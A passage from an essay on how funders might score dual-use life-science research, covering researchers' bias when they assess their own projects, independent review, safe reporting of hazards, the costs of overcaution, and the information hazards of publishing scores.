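The people who know most about a project usually want it to go ahead. Under RAND's framework, researchers score their own work. Leaders can send hard cases to a review board with outside experts but keep the final decision. The *Dual-Use Quickscan* of Vennis, Schaap and colleagues (2021), a web tool from the Dutch public health institute, likewise relies on scientists to assess whether others could misuse their research. Such tools can alert honest researchers to dangers they had overlooked but are a weak basis for allocating funding. Nobody could prove the pathogen team wrong if it put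 the chance of severe misuse at 1 per cent instead of 10, yet that one change would raise its project from −7.8 to about +8.2, enough to beat filtration.

Moving the decision to the funding agency may not help. *Insidious Insights* points out that the agencies that review such research often sponsor it too and lack security expertise. Security officials may be too cautious because they fear blame for an attack. It is better for the researchers to explain the project and for people with no stake in it, including scientists and security specialists, to estimate its benefit and harm. The funder should see each estimate, not only the average, because wide disagreement is itself a reason to flag the project.

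Researchers also need to feel safe reporting problems with their work. Atanda and colleagues describe a proposal by Ben Snyder and others for an independent authority that would impose graduated penalties but let researchers report problems without being punished. A scientist who discovers halfway through a project that its results are more dangerous than expected would then have less reason to hide it.

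Scoring could also make funders too cautious and block useful warnings. Lewis and colleagues suggest that censorship might only drive worrying research underground. Slow reviews add to the harm. Atanda and colleagues say that few biosecurity projects go through existing government reviews, partly because the process is slow and opaque.

Scoring can correct this bias as well as cause it. RAND's matrix records only harm, so reviewers have no figure for what would be lost by refusing a project. If a framework also estimates benefits, reviewers can see, for example, that withholding the flaw-finding tool altogether would sacrifice 7 units. To save time, RAND ends the first form early if the researcher sees no hazard and the leaders agree. A funder could do the same for projects like air filtration, and check occasionally that researchers aren't answering "no" just to avoid the paperwork.

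Publishing the scores can create an information hazard, because attackers could use a list of the projects that would help them most to choose what to read or try to copy. Official concern can have the same effect. Lewis and colleagues report that when governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan inferred that Western powers thought the weapons useful, then developed its own and used them in the Second World War. They also warn that a public outcry over a dangerous paper can reward scientists who want notoriety or citations.

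A funder can publish its method and the scores of safe projects while keeping the dangerous ones confidential. Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions consider publishing summaries with identifying details removed, or overall statistics. Summaries are safe only in large fields, because anyone who follows a small field could work out which laboratory had proposed an unusual experiment. Statistics reveal less, but a rejected applicant can't tell from them whether the reviewers were fair. The funder could let applicants see and appeal their own scores, and have an outside auditor check all the scores to see whether the reviewers treated similar projects alike.
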